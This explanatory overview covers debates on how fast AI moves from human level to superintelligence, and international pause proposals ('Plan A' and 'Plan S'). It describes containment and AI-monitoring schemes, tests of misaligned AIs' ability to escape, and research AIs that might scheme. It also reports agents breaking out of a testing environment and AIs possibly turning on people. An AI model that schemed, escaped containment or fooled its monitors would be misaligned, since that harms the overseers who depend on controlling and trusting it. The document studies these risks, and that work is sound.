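Byrnes concludes that only 0 to 30 person-years of research might separate an AI that seems irrelevant from a superintelligence. His upper estimate for calendar time is two years, in which fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work. At the low end, the training run that produces the first AI of this kind to impress anyone might also take it to superintelligence, perhaps within a week. He expects training to cause little delay. He thinks one gaming graphics card might have enough computing power to train a human-level AI, and he expects a full run to take a couple of weeks with somewhat more hardware.

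None of this requires the AI to improve itself. Byrnes thinks it probably could, but that this would only shorten an already short period. The AI would also be a poor assistant for alignment research, because by the time it could contribute, inventing superintelligence would take only a little more iteration, while alignment would still need difficult conceptual work.

By contrast, Byrnes calculates that *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, assumed it would take millions of person-years of research to cover the same distance. Its *Takeoff Forecast* estimated that if people did the research without AI and only software improved, they would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, and another 95 to get from there to superintelligence. The 80% range for the second step ran from 2.4 years to a million years.

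The scenario still moves quickly because, in its forecast, AI speeds up research 25-fold at the first of these milestones and 250-fold at the second. Dividing 19 years by 25 gives about nine months, and dividing 95 years by 250 gives under five months. The forecast's median dates were even closer together, with nine months for both steps combined, partly because AI would keep getting faster along the way. The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a new model in December 2025.

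In terms of Bostrom's formula, *AI 2027* describes high recalcitrance and overwhelming optimization power, while Byrnes expects low recalcitrance and no need for unusual effort. In *AI 2027*, taking AI off capabilities research would lengthen the interval from months to decades. In Byrnes's account it would change little, because a small human team could finish the work. He thinks a group that was far ahead and kept its method secret could deliberately slow down, but would gain months at best.

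### Would the new kind of AI arrive so suddenly?

Byrnes admits that very profitable technologies rarely remain undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he gives wheeled suitcases as an example. The most detailed objections concern what would happen after the discovery. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that a crude version of the new method would come first, and that developers would combine it with LLMs and run it on the huge data centres they already had. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much bigger machine to train a system that automated large parts of AI research. Greenblatt also noted that a simple idea can take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but researchers needed many years to develop them.

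Byrnes argues that for progress to be gradual, something must keep the AI from reaching superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research while still letting it be impressive, and he can't think what that would be. Greenblatt suggests that the obstacle could be inefficiency. Early versions might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain does to learn the same things, and researchers would take a while to close the gap.

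Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled Go player (2 standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5) might take 30 to 300 times as much compute with the method behind AlphaZero. For AI in general, Greenblatt expected a tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations once AI matched the top humans. At that rate, the same gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute, unless researchers found more efficient methods.

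Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by small improvements, each of which has to be useful by itself. The brain's method might therefore combine 20 separate innovations, and AI with only some of them might be mediocre or very expensive. Byrnes replied that such an AI would still be worse than LLMs, so it would appear while nobody was paying attention. A third commenter supported him with a comparison to steam engines, which people developed from cruder working machines. Someone who copies a modern steam engine part by part, however, may have nothing that works until the last part is in place.

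This reply depends on LLMs being good enough to overshadow the early versions but never good enough to do research independently. Byrnes compared LLMs' role in research to the role of programming tools and search engines, and left his reasons for other essays. The comparison no longer fits well, because agents at the leading companies were proposing and testing some of their own ideas by November 2026.

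Byrnes has continued to defend the premise. He argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) that LLMs still get their abilities mainly from imitation and much less from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A commenter thought the evidence supported only a weaker claim, that imitation gives a model its basic concepts and reinforcement learning then reshapes them to some degree. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that imitation can't teach a model to keep learning the way people do. A commenter there cited new work by Sakana AI on updating an LLM almost instantly from a document.

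If LLMs do become autonomous researchers, one of them might find the new method, which could abruptly end an interval that began with LLMs. Byrnes thinks people will probably find it first, but says it hardly matters who does.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law to estimate how soon a discovery of this size might come. Under this rule, something that has lasted t years has a probability of t ÷ (t + s) of lasting another s years. Nothing as big as LLMs and the design they are based on had been discovered for nine years, so the chance of another such breakthrough within three years was 1 − 9/12, or 25%. For a breakthrough as big as modern deep learning, which was 16 years old, the chance reached 25% in about five years. The method is crude, but Alexander thinks the growing number of researchers, and AI's own contributions, should bring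 the date forward. The leading companies already have the data centres to scale up a new method at once.

Alexander thinks a new method would most likely start where LLMs had stopped and continue at about the same rate, without a jump in progress. Companies have little reason to gamble on one while LLMs keep improving, so they would probably switch when LLMs stalled.

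## The case for an international pause, at top-expert level or before it

Most forecasts of a short interval assume that companies keep racing during it. Two proposals would have governments end the race by international agreement. Plan A would let AI become more capable slowly until it matched the best human experts, then hold it at that level for years. Plan S, short for "shut it all down", would halt new capabilities before AI reached that level.

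AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and three colleagues published in July 2026, recommends Plan A. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Alexander, who wrote a small part of *AI 2040*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the US government makes only good decisions in the story, while other governments act as the group would expect, which includes trying to cheat.

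The scenario also sketches what might happen if the United States sabotaged its rivals (Plan B), spent its lead on safety work (Plan C) or raced (Plan D). Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, treats Plans A and S as versions of one strategy, because both depend on a global pause. They would need many of the same things at first, including politicians who take the danger seriously and technology to check that everyone complies.

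### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. Companies stop training new models for about a year while the two countries declare their data centres and install monitoring equipment. Training then resumes under a ceiling on capability, which the governments raise together. AI reaches the top-expert-dominating level around 2035. The governments keep it there until they are very confident they can align something stronger, which takes another five years.

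AI Futures Project estimates that without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, two months after top-expert-dominating AI. Plan A would therefore lengthen that gap to about five years.

In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo described four principles behind the plan:

1. Buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion.
2. Make AI research completely transparent. Companies would publish how they train their models and what is happening in their research clusters, although customers' conversations would stay private.
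3. Spread AI widely, so that no company or government has far better AI than everyone else.
4. Keep progress reversible, so that a broken agreement returns the world to roughly where it was before. The plan would do this partly by having each side ready to destroy the data centres built since the deal.

The third principle follows largely from the first two. If research is public and nobody is racing ahead, other companies and countries can catch up. Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries could see what those companies were doing.

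In the scenario from Kokotajlo's group, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. A dividend paid to every citizen replaces wages. Governments eventually limit growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and letting countries trade their allowances. These economic forecasts are among the least certain parts of the scenario, but the safety argument doesn't require growth to be nearly that fast.

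### Why stop at top-expert level?

Alexander gives two reasons for stopping there. First, the AIs would still be fairly similar to today's, so methods that mostly work on today's models might mostly work on them. Second, if those methods failed, people could still contain AIs of this ability, but not a superintelligence. Plan A aims to stop AI development near the top of what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot".

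Containment is the more important of the two. The data centres' connections to the outside would be so slow that copying a model out over the network would take decades, and guards would search visitors for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the contained AIs did and report anything suspicious to people. Testers would keep attacking the defences, with help from AIs pretending to be misaligned. Researchers would also create some actually misaligned AIs in isolation, to check that they weren't good enough at hacking and manipulation to escape. If an AI made progress towards escaping anyway, people would be prepared to bargain with it.

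The plan also relies on reading the AIs' written reasoning, which OpenAI's chief scientist said in 2026 that the company was becoming less able to do. Alexander answers that companies would have no reason to adopt unreadable reasoning once the race was over. Similarly, the OpenAI agents that broke out of a testing environment in summer 2026 belonged to a company in a hurry, and Plan A would give companies years to build better defences. But companies would also have many more AIs to contain, because the pause would hold the AIs' quality constant but not their number, which Kokotajlo expects to double once or twice a year. At that rate, the number of AIs, which would already think much faster than people, would grow by a factor of between 32 and about 1,000 over five years.

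### What the AIs would do during the pause

Many of the AIs would do ordinary work, such as running businesses, building houses and curing diseases. Some would advise voters and politicians. Alexander says the group hopes that AI forecasters with a good record could persuade people to support sensible policies, which would make it easier to keep the agreement going.

Billions of others would work on alignment. As Alexander describes it, this work has several stages:

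1. People get useful research out of AIs that they don't yet trust, while keeping them contained. The first goal is to make the AIs trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research.
2. The AIs then put tens of billions of researcher-years into the alignment problem. At best, they replace today's neural networks with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, or at least that it will let people correct it.
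3. Meanwhile, people decide what values AI should have, and how far it should obey governments.
4. Around 2040, if people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over the few decisions that could wreck everything, such as launching nuclear weapons. Elected and other human leaders still make ordinary policy.
5. The AIs build superintelligence only when they have an alignment method that will work for it, which is a higher standard than the one they had to meet themselves.

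In the scenario, the last stage begins soon after the fourth, but Alexander says this is only to keep the story moving. He says that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

The first stage is the hardest to be confident about, because the AIs doing the research might be scheming, and Kokotajlo doubts that tests would reliably reveal it. He expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design. The plan therefore sets no deadline for ending the pause, which can continue if the alignment problem is still unsolved in 2040.

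### More compute, less software progress

Under Plan A, governments would try to make most of the improvement in AI come from larger training runs instead of better software. Inspectors can count chips, so governments can control how much compute goes into a training run. But once researchers publish a better algorithm, nobody can take it back, and a hidden project can use it too.

Plan A's rule that companies publish their research makes this problem worse in one way, because discoveries spread immediately. But it should also reduce the number of discoveries, because a company that can't keep an algorithm secret has less to gain from finding it. The finished models would stay private, because a hidden project that stole or downloaded one could use it to start its own intelligence explosion.

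Some readers thought this restraint was too weak. In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, one argued that researchers would probably discover a far more efficient way for AI to learn, and that under Plan A they would publish it. Anyone with modest hardware could then build superintelligence, as Byrnes also fears. This reader wanted governments to restrict AI research as they restrict research on nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo was open to stricter rules if there was enough political will, but thought secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter objected that if only the American and Chinese governments knew the new method, each could use it without the other finding out.

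How much this matters depends on whether such a method exists. A defender of the plan attributed about 90% of algorithmic progress to methods that work only with a lot of compute. If that is right, limits on data centres would also slow most software progress. But the remaining 10% could include the discovery Byrnes has in mind.

Regulators might also struggle to tell which research improves capabilities. One critic imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about training data meant to make its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the model is also a little smarter, though it scores no higher on the standard tests, and they complain that the paper is too vague to fully reconstruct what the company did. The American regulator has to decide whether to object, while also handling complaints about a biased European model, an overly persuasive Brazilian model, and American companies.

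Someone who worked on the scenario's publication suggested doing the reverse, by severely restricting the supply of chips and letting software progress continue at whatever pace that allowed. This might gain 15 to 30 years. It would also avoid building up a stock of compute that could speed up a new race if the agreement broke down. Plan A allows this buildup despite the danger, so that capable AIs can be working on alignment within a few years.

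### Plan S

The most developed version of Plan S is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People could keep using existing AI. The agreement would last until developers could build superintelligence without risking a catastrophe, and an international body would decide when to change the rules. The premise, stated in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely be catastrophic, whoever built it.

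The AI Futures Project prefers a milder version. Countries would halt new capabilities for at least three to five years, then resume much more slowly than in Plan A. They would still intend to build top-expert-dominating AI and eventually superintelligence. This version becomes more like Plan A over time, because once an international body starts approving new models, it faces the same safety decisions that Plan A's governments face from the second year.

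Supporters of Plan S like its simple rule, which is to train no new AI until there is very strong agreement that doing so is a good idea. Plan A asks governments to keep judging which AI is safe enough to build while dozens of companies press them for permission, and nobody yet knows how to write rules that separate a good safety case from a bad one. One supporter of Plan S thought that Plan A made sense only if governments turned out to be surprisingly competent, and that a one-year pause was too short to break the companies' momentum. They also pointed to human cloning and, to some extent, nuclear power as technologies that societies have held back. Cloning is a weak precedent because few companies stood to profit from it. Nuclear power is a better one, although countries that gave it up could burn coal or gas instead.

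The simple rule, which allows nothing beyond today's models, also has a boundary that every government can see. Stopping at the level of the best human experts would require governments to agree on what a model can do. Once countries have crossed the first boundary together, they may find it harder to stop at the second.

Other supporters doubt that anyone could keep top-expert AI under control. Even if the best methods worked, every company would have to apply them properly every time for years, and a single failure could be enough to lose control. These supporters also doubt that the AIs would speed up the research that matters. The AIs of 2026 were good at writing code and running experiments, but one critic thought that the hardest parts of alignment needed exceptional conceptual work, which AI showed little sign of being able to do. Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on the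 same issue, whether alignment research divides into pieces that an AI of ordinary professional ability could handle.

Soares thinks Plan A probably wouldn't work as written, though he also calls it the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen. The blogger thezvi quotes his reasons in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Soares thinks people who worked on alignment with AIs would probably settle on wrong answers. People would be unlikely to accept the honest answer, that superintelligence was far too dangerous to build with anything like modern methods. But he doesn't think attempting Plan A would certainly be fatal, because if those working on alignment were unusually competent and lucky, the evidence they gathered might persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S.

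A halt would have to achieve something besides delay, and some supporters want to use it to make people more intelligent, for example by choosing or altering genes, so that wiser people can decide what to do about AI. One supporter said that humanity might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. Kokotajlo thinks enhancement is less important than these supporters believe, because enhanced people might just build superintelligence sooner. He also thinks it almost impossible to raise the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations within 30 years, and unlikely even within 60. If he is right, this version of Plan S needs an agreement that lasts for generations.

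The two plans are hard to compare fairly because Plan A is much more detailed. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) notes that no rival plan has a public scenario of nearly the same depth, and says that a plan nobody has tried to write out step by step is more likely to have hidden problems. Critics can object to Plan A's data centres in Canada and Mongolia because the scenario specifies them. Plan S's supporters haven't had to answer many questions of this kind.

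### The risk that the agreement fails

Lifland considers Plan S much better than racing but worse than Plan A, mainly because agreements break down. Lifland estimates a roughly 35 to 40% risk that an agreement will collapse or lose much of its force within five years, split about evenly between the two, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

Alexander's precedents suggest that an international pause could eventually break down. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. An AI agreement would also become harder to maintain as cheaper chips and better algorithms made it easier to build dangerous AI in secret. Alexander reports the group's estimate that a hidden project with 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than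 a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That would be enough time for Plan A, but perhaps not for a 30-year halt.

If the yearly risk stayed constant, Lifland's estimate would imply that an agreement had an 8 to 10% chance of failing in any given year. The chance of failure would be about one in four within three years, around 60% within ten, and over 90% within 30. Plan A takes ten years, so on these figures its agreement would probably fail or weaken badly before the plan was complete.

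Lifland argues that Plan A would do more good than Plan S before the agreement collapsed. If it collapsed after three years, the world under Plan A would have spent some of that time using better AIs for alignment research and for improving its own decisions. Under Plan S, the world would have gained three years and whatever people had achieved in that time with older AI. Researchers would also have learned less about AIs that were nearly capable of taking over, because nobody would have built any.

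Plan A pays for this with an extra danger, since governments might misjudge a model and let capabilities rise too far. A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on the risk of failure. Let

- p be the chance that the agreement fails before a halt would have ended,
- b be the amount by which the AIs' work up to that point would reduce the chance of catastrophe in the new race, and
- m be the chance that raising capabilities early causes a catastrophe by itself.

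If both plans turn out equally well whenever the agreement holds, Plan A is better when

p × b > m.

Suppose m is 4%. If p is 40%, as in Lifland's higher estimate, the AIs' work has to make the new race only 10 percentage points safer. If p is 5%, it has to make it 80 points safer, which is hardly possible. Lifland accepts this implication and would rate the plans about equal, with Plan S possibly ahead, if the risk of failure were very low. Even then, Lifland would want to build superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects would remain dangerous in the meantime.

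Many supporters of Plan S could accept Lifland's 35 to 40% and still prefer a halt. They think b is small, because AI can't do the decisive research, and m is large, because top-expert AI is hard to control. If b is zero, Plan A is worse than Plan S whatever the value of p. And b could be negative if the extra compute made the new race faster, which is why Plan A's threat to destroy data centres must be credible.

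The two plans may also have different values of p. Lifland guesses that a halt would be more likely to fail, since better AI could help countries verify and stabilise the agreement, but isn't confident because AI progress could also cause upheaval. The AI Futures Project as a whole isn't certain that Plan A is better. In a reply to a critic, it called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

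### Whether there is time for either plan

Kokotajlo doesn't expect the world to solve these problems in time. He told Rodriguez and Cox that it probably could if it carried out Plan A really well, but *Plan A* puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5 to 20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

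Kokotajlo thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only people did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AIs of human ability, working at 100 times human speed, could finish it in a few years. They would do as much thinking in one year as 100 billion human researchers. This assumption is demanding, because the AIs must already be aligned before anyone can rely on their work, and Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people.

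The schedule has also become harder to meet. In November 2026, four months after the scenario came out, Lifland and colleagues forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, the level at which Plan A is supposed to pause, would exist before 2028. In the scenario, governments don't sign the agreement until 2029.

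As a stopgap, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies disclose how they use their compute, let an independent auditor check the figures, and from January 2027 use no more than 15% of that compute for capabilities research. They estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up either Plan A or Plan S. An explosion due in 2027 would come in 2028, so governments would still have to reach their agreement sooner than they do in the scenario.

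## The case that AI research would slow down without a pause

Plans A and S both need governments to act within a year or two. Some sceptics think there is much less hurry. They accept that AI will do more and more AI research, but they expect other constraints to slow progress, such as a shortage of computing power or tasks that only people can do. If they are right, AI could stay near human level for many years without anyone enforcing a limit.

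### From delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion

In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research work AI was doing, and some readers took it as a sign that superintelligence was near. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University disagreed. Narayanan listed six things that people tend to run together, which mean roughly the following:

1. Task delegation: a researcher gives an AI a job and supervises it.
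2. Task automation: the AI does the job without help.
3. Process automation: AI also does everything that connects one job to the next.
4. Faster progress: the automated process produces better AI sooner than people would have.
5. Recursive self-improvement: AI builds its own successor, which builds the next one.
6. Intelligence explosion: the rounds of improvement speed up until years of progress take months.

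Narayanan's main evidence is what happened to software engineering. In 2025 many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, companies would produce vastly more software and no longer need engineers. Many companies have since more or less reached the point where AI writes nearly all their code. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it isn't clear that their users are better off. Narayanan explained why in a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly, the whole job would be only one and a half times as fast.

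Narayanan expects companies to hand AI any research task they understand well enough to specify, while people do the "interstitial" work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise. He also doubts that making researchers more productive will speed up progress. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and AI could worsen the slowdown if everyone uses similar models and has similar ideas.

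Even an AI that built its own successor might be only a modest advance. In the talk, Narayanan pointed out that a company could say its language model had done this if the model suggested thousands of small changes to its own design, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked. Programs have tuned AI models in this way for years. At the other extreme, AI would replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas go into AI. Narayanan expects the first such systems to be nearer the modest end, because AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check. Speed and efficiency are easy to check, but nobody knows how to score creativity.

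The writer Eryk Salvaggio writes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that many recent gains in coding and mathematics came from training models on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. He argues that a self-improving system would also need an automatic signal to replace human judgment at all the other steps of research, such as choosing a hypothesis or abandoning a failed approach. He cites an experiment in which AI agents tried to answer research questions from unpublished papers. The agents managed the engineering but persisted with approaches that were plainly failing. Narayanan, whose team ran the experiment, doesn't base his own argument on it, because he thinks AI could overcome such weaknesses soon.

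His case depends on people remaining in the process, which he also considers essential for keeping AI under control. He wants regulators to focus on the fully closed loop, in which AI builds AI without people, and he welcomed OpenAI's statement that it shouldn't pursue this until it can do so safely. But companies in a race have a strong incentive to remove a person who slows them down. If people stay in the process only because a regulator requires it, the slowdown still depends on an enforced limit.

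### How strong the feedback loop is

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates from current data that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away.

A loop that weak would still help. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each improvement in AI led to another a fifth as large. The total would be 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25 times the original improvement. The loop would therefore add 25% to progress, but progress would stop if people stopped contributing. If each improvement led to another just as large, the process could continue without them.

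Naam adds that AI companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up their pace, and that by September 2026 there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which is an acceleration but not a runaway one. Chan and colleagues agree that AI's contribution has not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, but they think the newest systems are probably getting close. They also expect the loop to strengthen as AI takes over more of the research, because each software advance then speeds up a larger share of the work. An estimate made while people still did much of the research could therefore be a poor guide to what happens once AI does all of it.

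Naam concedes that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly predicts at least a year of rapid progress but no sudden takeoff. So neither predicts that AI will stay at human level. Noah Smith, who published Naam's article on his blog, takes no position on whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" with or without one. A weak loop might stretch the interval from months to years, but AI would keep improving.

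### Chips for experiments

A company that suddenly had a million automated researchers would still have the same number of chips, and the researchers would have to share them. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Good researchers discard bad ideas before testing them and learn a lot from small tests, but they eventually need compute to find out whether an idea works.

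Economists describe this trade-off with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, so a company that is short of one can make do with more of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarcer holds back the research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for the total research effort F:

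F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here K is the compute available for research, L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, and γ is the weight given to compute. Suppose K and L both start at 1 and have equal weight, and research labour then grows a hundredfold while compute stays the same.

- If σ is 2.58, research effort rises about 35-fold, and more researchers would raise it further.
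- If σ is 0.5, research effort roughly doubles, and no number of researchers could more than double it.
- If σ is close to 0, research effort hardly rises at all.

Whitfill and Wu show that software alone could produce an explosion if both σ and the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require improvements to get easier to find as software got better. They consider this implausible because even a fixed team of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

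To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers were good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee, and they did. The estimate of 2.58 means that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%.

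The second version of the model allowed for the possibility that tests on small models reveal little about large ones. Instead of raw compute, Whitfill and Wu counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models:

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute),

where x is larger the better researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

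The same data gave opposite results because leading models grew so quickly. Each unit of compute became cheaper, but a near-full-size experiment needed so many more units that its price rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. In the first version, they were buying much more of something that had become cheap, as expected if compute can substitute for researchers. In the second, they were spending more on something that had become expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

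It is hard to say which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for the ratio of research to training compute, from a 2024 news report about OpenAI, and applied it to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-full-size experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is doubtful for a different reason. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but it changed it completely. With only four companies, neither estimate would be strong evidence even with better data.

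The disagreement is over whether useful experiments must grow along with the leading models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, and that more research might improve these predictions. If AI kept shrinking useful experiments relative to full-size training runs, the same chips could run a growing number of experiments and the bottleneck would ease. More efficient algorithms wouldn't be enough by themselves, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and full-size training runs by the same factor.

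Experiments also compete for compute with running the AI researchers and training new models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates these three uses and considers how a shortage in any of them could weaken the loop. Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. A data shortage may slow AI research less than fields such as biology, where agents may have to wait for slow and costly experiments. AI could therefore become superhuman at AI research while remaining closer to human level elsewhere, but that wouldn't stop it from building its successor.

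### The length of training runs

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and automated researchers can't benefit from a better model until it exists. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much this would slow an intelligence explosion, but they describe two ways to reduce the delay. Developers could keep improving a finished model instead of training a new one. They could also make training more efficient. If efficiency doubled, a three-month run could reach the same level of ability in six weeks on the same chips, but a company that used the gain this way wouldn't also get a better model from it. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either method could go.

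In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord studies how such delays affect the mathematics of the feedback loop. Some economic models of AI predict growth that becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord shows that this can't happen unless the generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Such growth is therefore harder to achieve than those models suggest.

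But Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. Suppose that every generation took three months, but that the first made AI software twice as good, the second multiplied its quality by four, the third by eight and the fourth by sixteen. After a year the software would be 2 × 4 × 8 × 16 = 1,024 times as good. Long training runs would rule out an explosion that takes days, but they wouldn't ensure an interval of many years.

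### When one step stays slow

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, and that AI can speed up 90 days' worth of the work but not the other 10. If AI does its part ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, which is about 5 times as fast as before. If AI does its part a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over 10 days. No AI, however fast, could make the whole project more than 10 times as fast. In general, if h is the share of the work that AI can't speed up and s is how much faster it does the rest, then

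overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [h + (1 − h) ÷ s],

which can never exceed 1 ÷ h.

This is the mathematical core of Narayanan's argument about interstitial work. Even a company that automated 99% of the work could go at most 100 times as fast. But a hundredfold speed-up would compress a decade of research into about five weeks, so the argument supports a long interval only if h, the share of the work people still do, is fairly large and stays that way.

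Economists who take the possibility of an explosion seriously reply that h would shrink. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models an economy with several kinds of research, including hardware as well as software. Progress in one field helps the others, and the wealth it creates pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if together these effects outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In this model, hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent explosive growth as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. AI would presumably have become superintelligent well before then.

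*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a single number, μ, to represent how fast the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Whenever technology improves by 1%, that share falls by μ%. If μ were 0.5, a hundredfold improvement would reduce the share to a tenth of what it was. In the example above, the human part of the project would fall from 10% to 1%, and the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 times to 100 times.

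These results depend on a condition, and nobody knows whether it holds. Chan and colleagues point out that no data show which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back the rest. Narayanan's software example shows that the remaining tasks can matter a great deal at first, but companies had been writing nearly all their code with AI for a year at most, which is too short a time to tell how long those tasks will remain.

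### Too many researchers at once

Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run millions of automated researchers, but it might not find enough for them to do. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can at least make twice as much of the same product, whereas two research teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one team would.

The economist Phil Trammell argues that models of an intelligence explosion ignore a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. Most of them assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, but also that enough researchers could make progress as fast as one likes. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the counterexample of a factory that makes robots. However many of today's engineers joined the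 team, they couldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

AI research has at least two limits of this kind. Some computations within a training run or experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from one another's results and avoid duplication. Trammell thinks AI will be much better at this than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know, but he expects this advantage to raise the limit once, not remove it. Copies of one model also tend to share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

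Trammell uses "parallelization technology" for anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as an accurate simulator or software that coordinates a team of AI agents. What happens after AI takes over research depends on how quickly this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growing number of automated researchers, the usual models are right.
- If it improves faster than technology in general but can't keep up with the number of researchers, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
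- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, progress may become faster than it is now without continuing to accelerate.

The sceptics' argument depends on the third case. Trammell doesn't claim that this case is the most likely, and he still thinks automated research would probably produce a technological explosion. Automated researchers could speed up progress by becoming more intelligent as well as more numerous, and developers might be able to make them think more differently from one another than people do. He proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping within a fixed time. Researchers would then have to test whether better coordination tools moved that point.

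### How 25 researchers divided

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed doubt about explosive growth because of technical constraints. Eleven named compute as a possible limit, and five named data.

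Fifteen people distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce many ideas. This supports Narayanan's view of which work would be left for people. But one professor expected that once people became the bottleneck, companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means".

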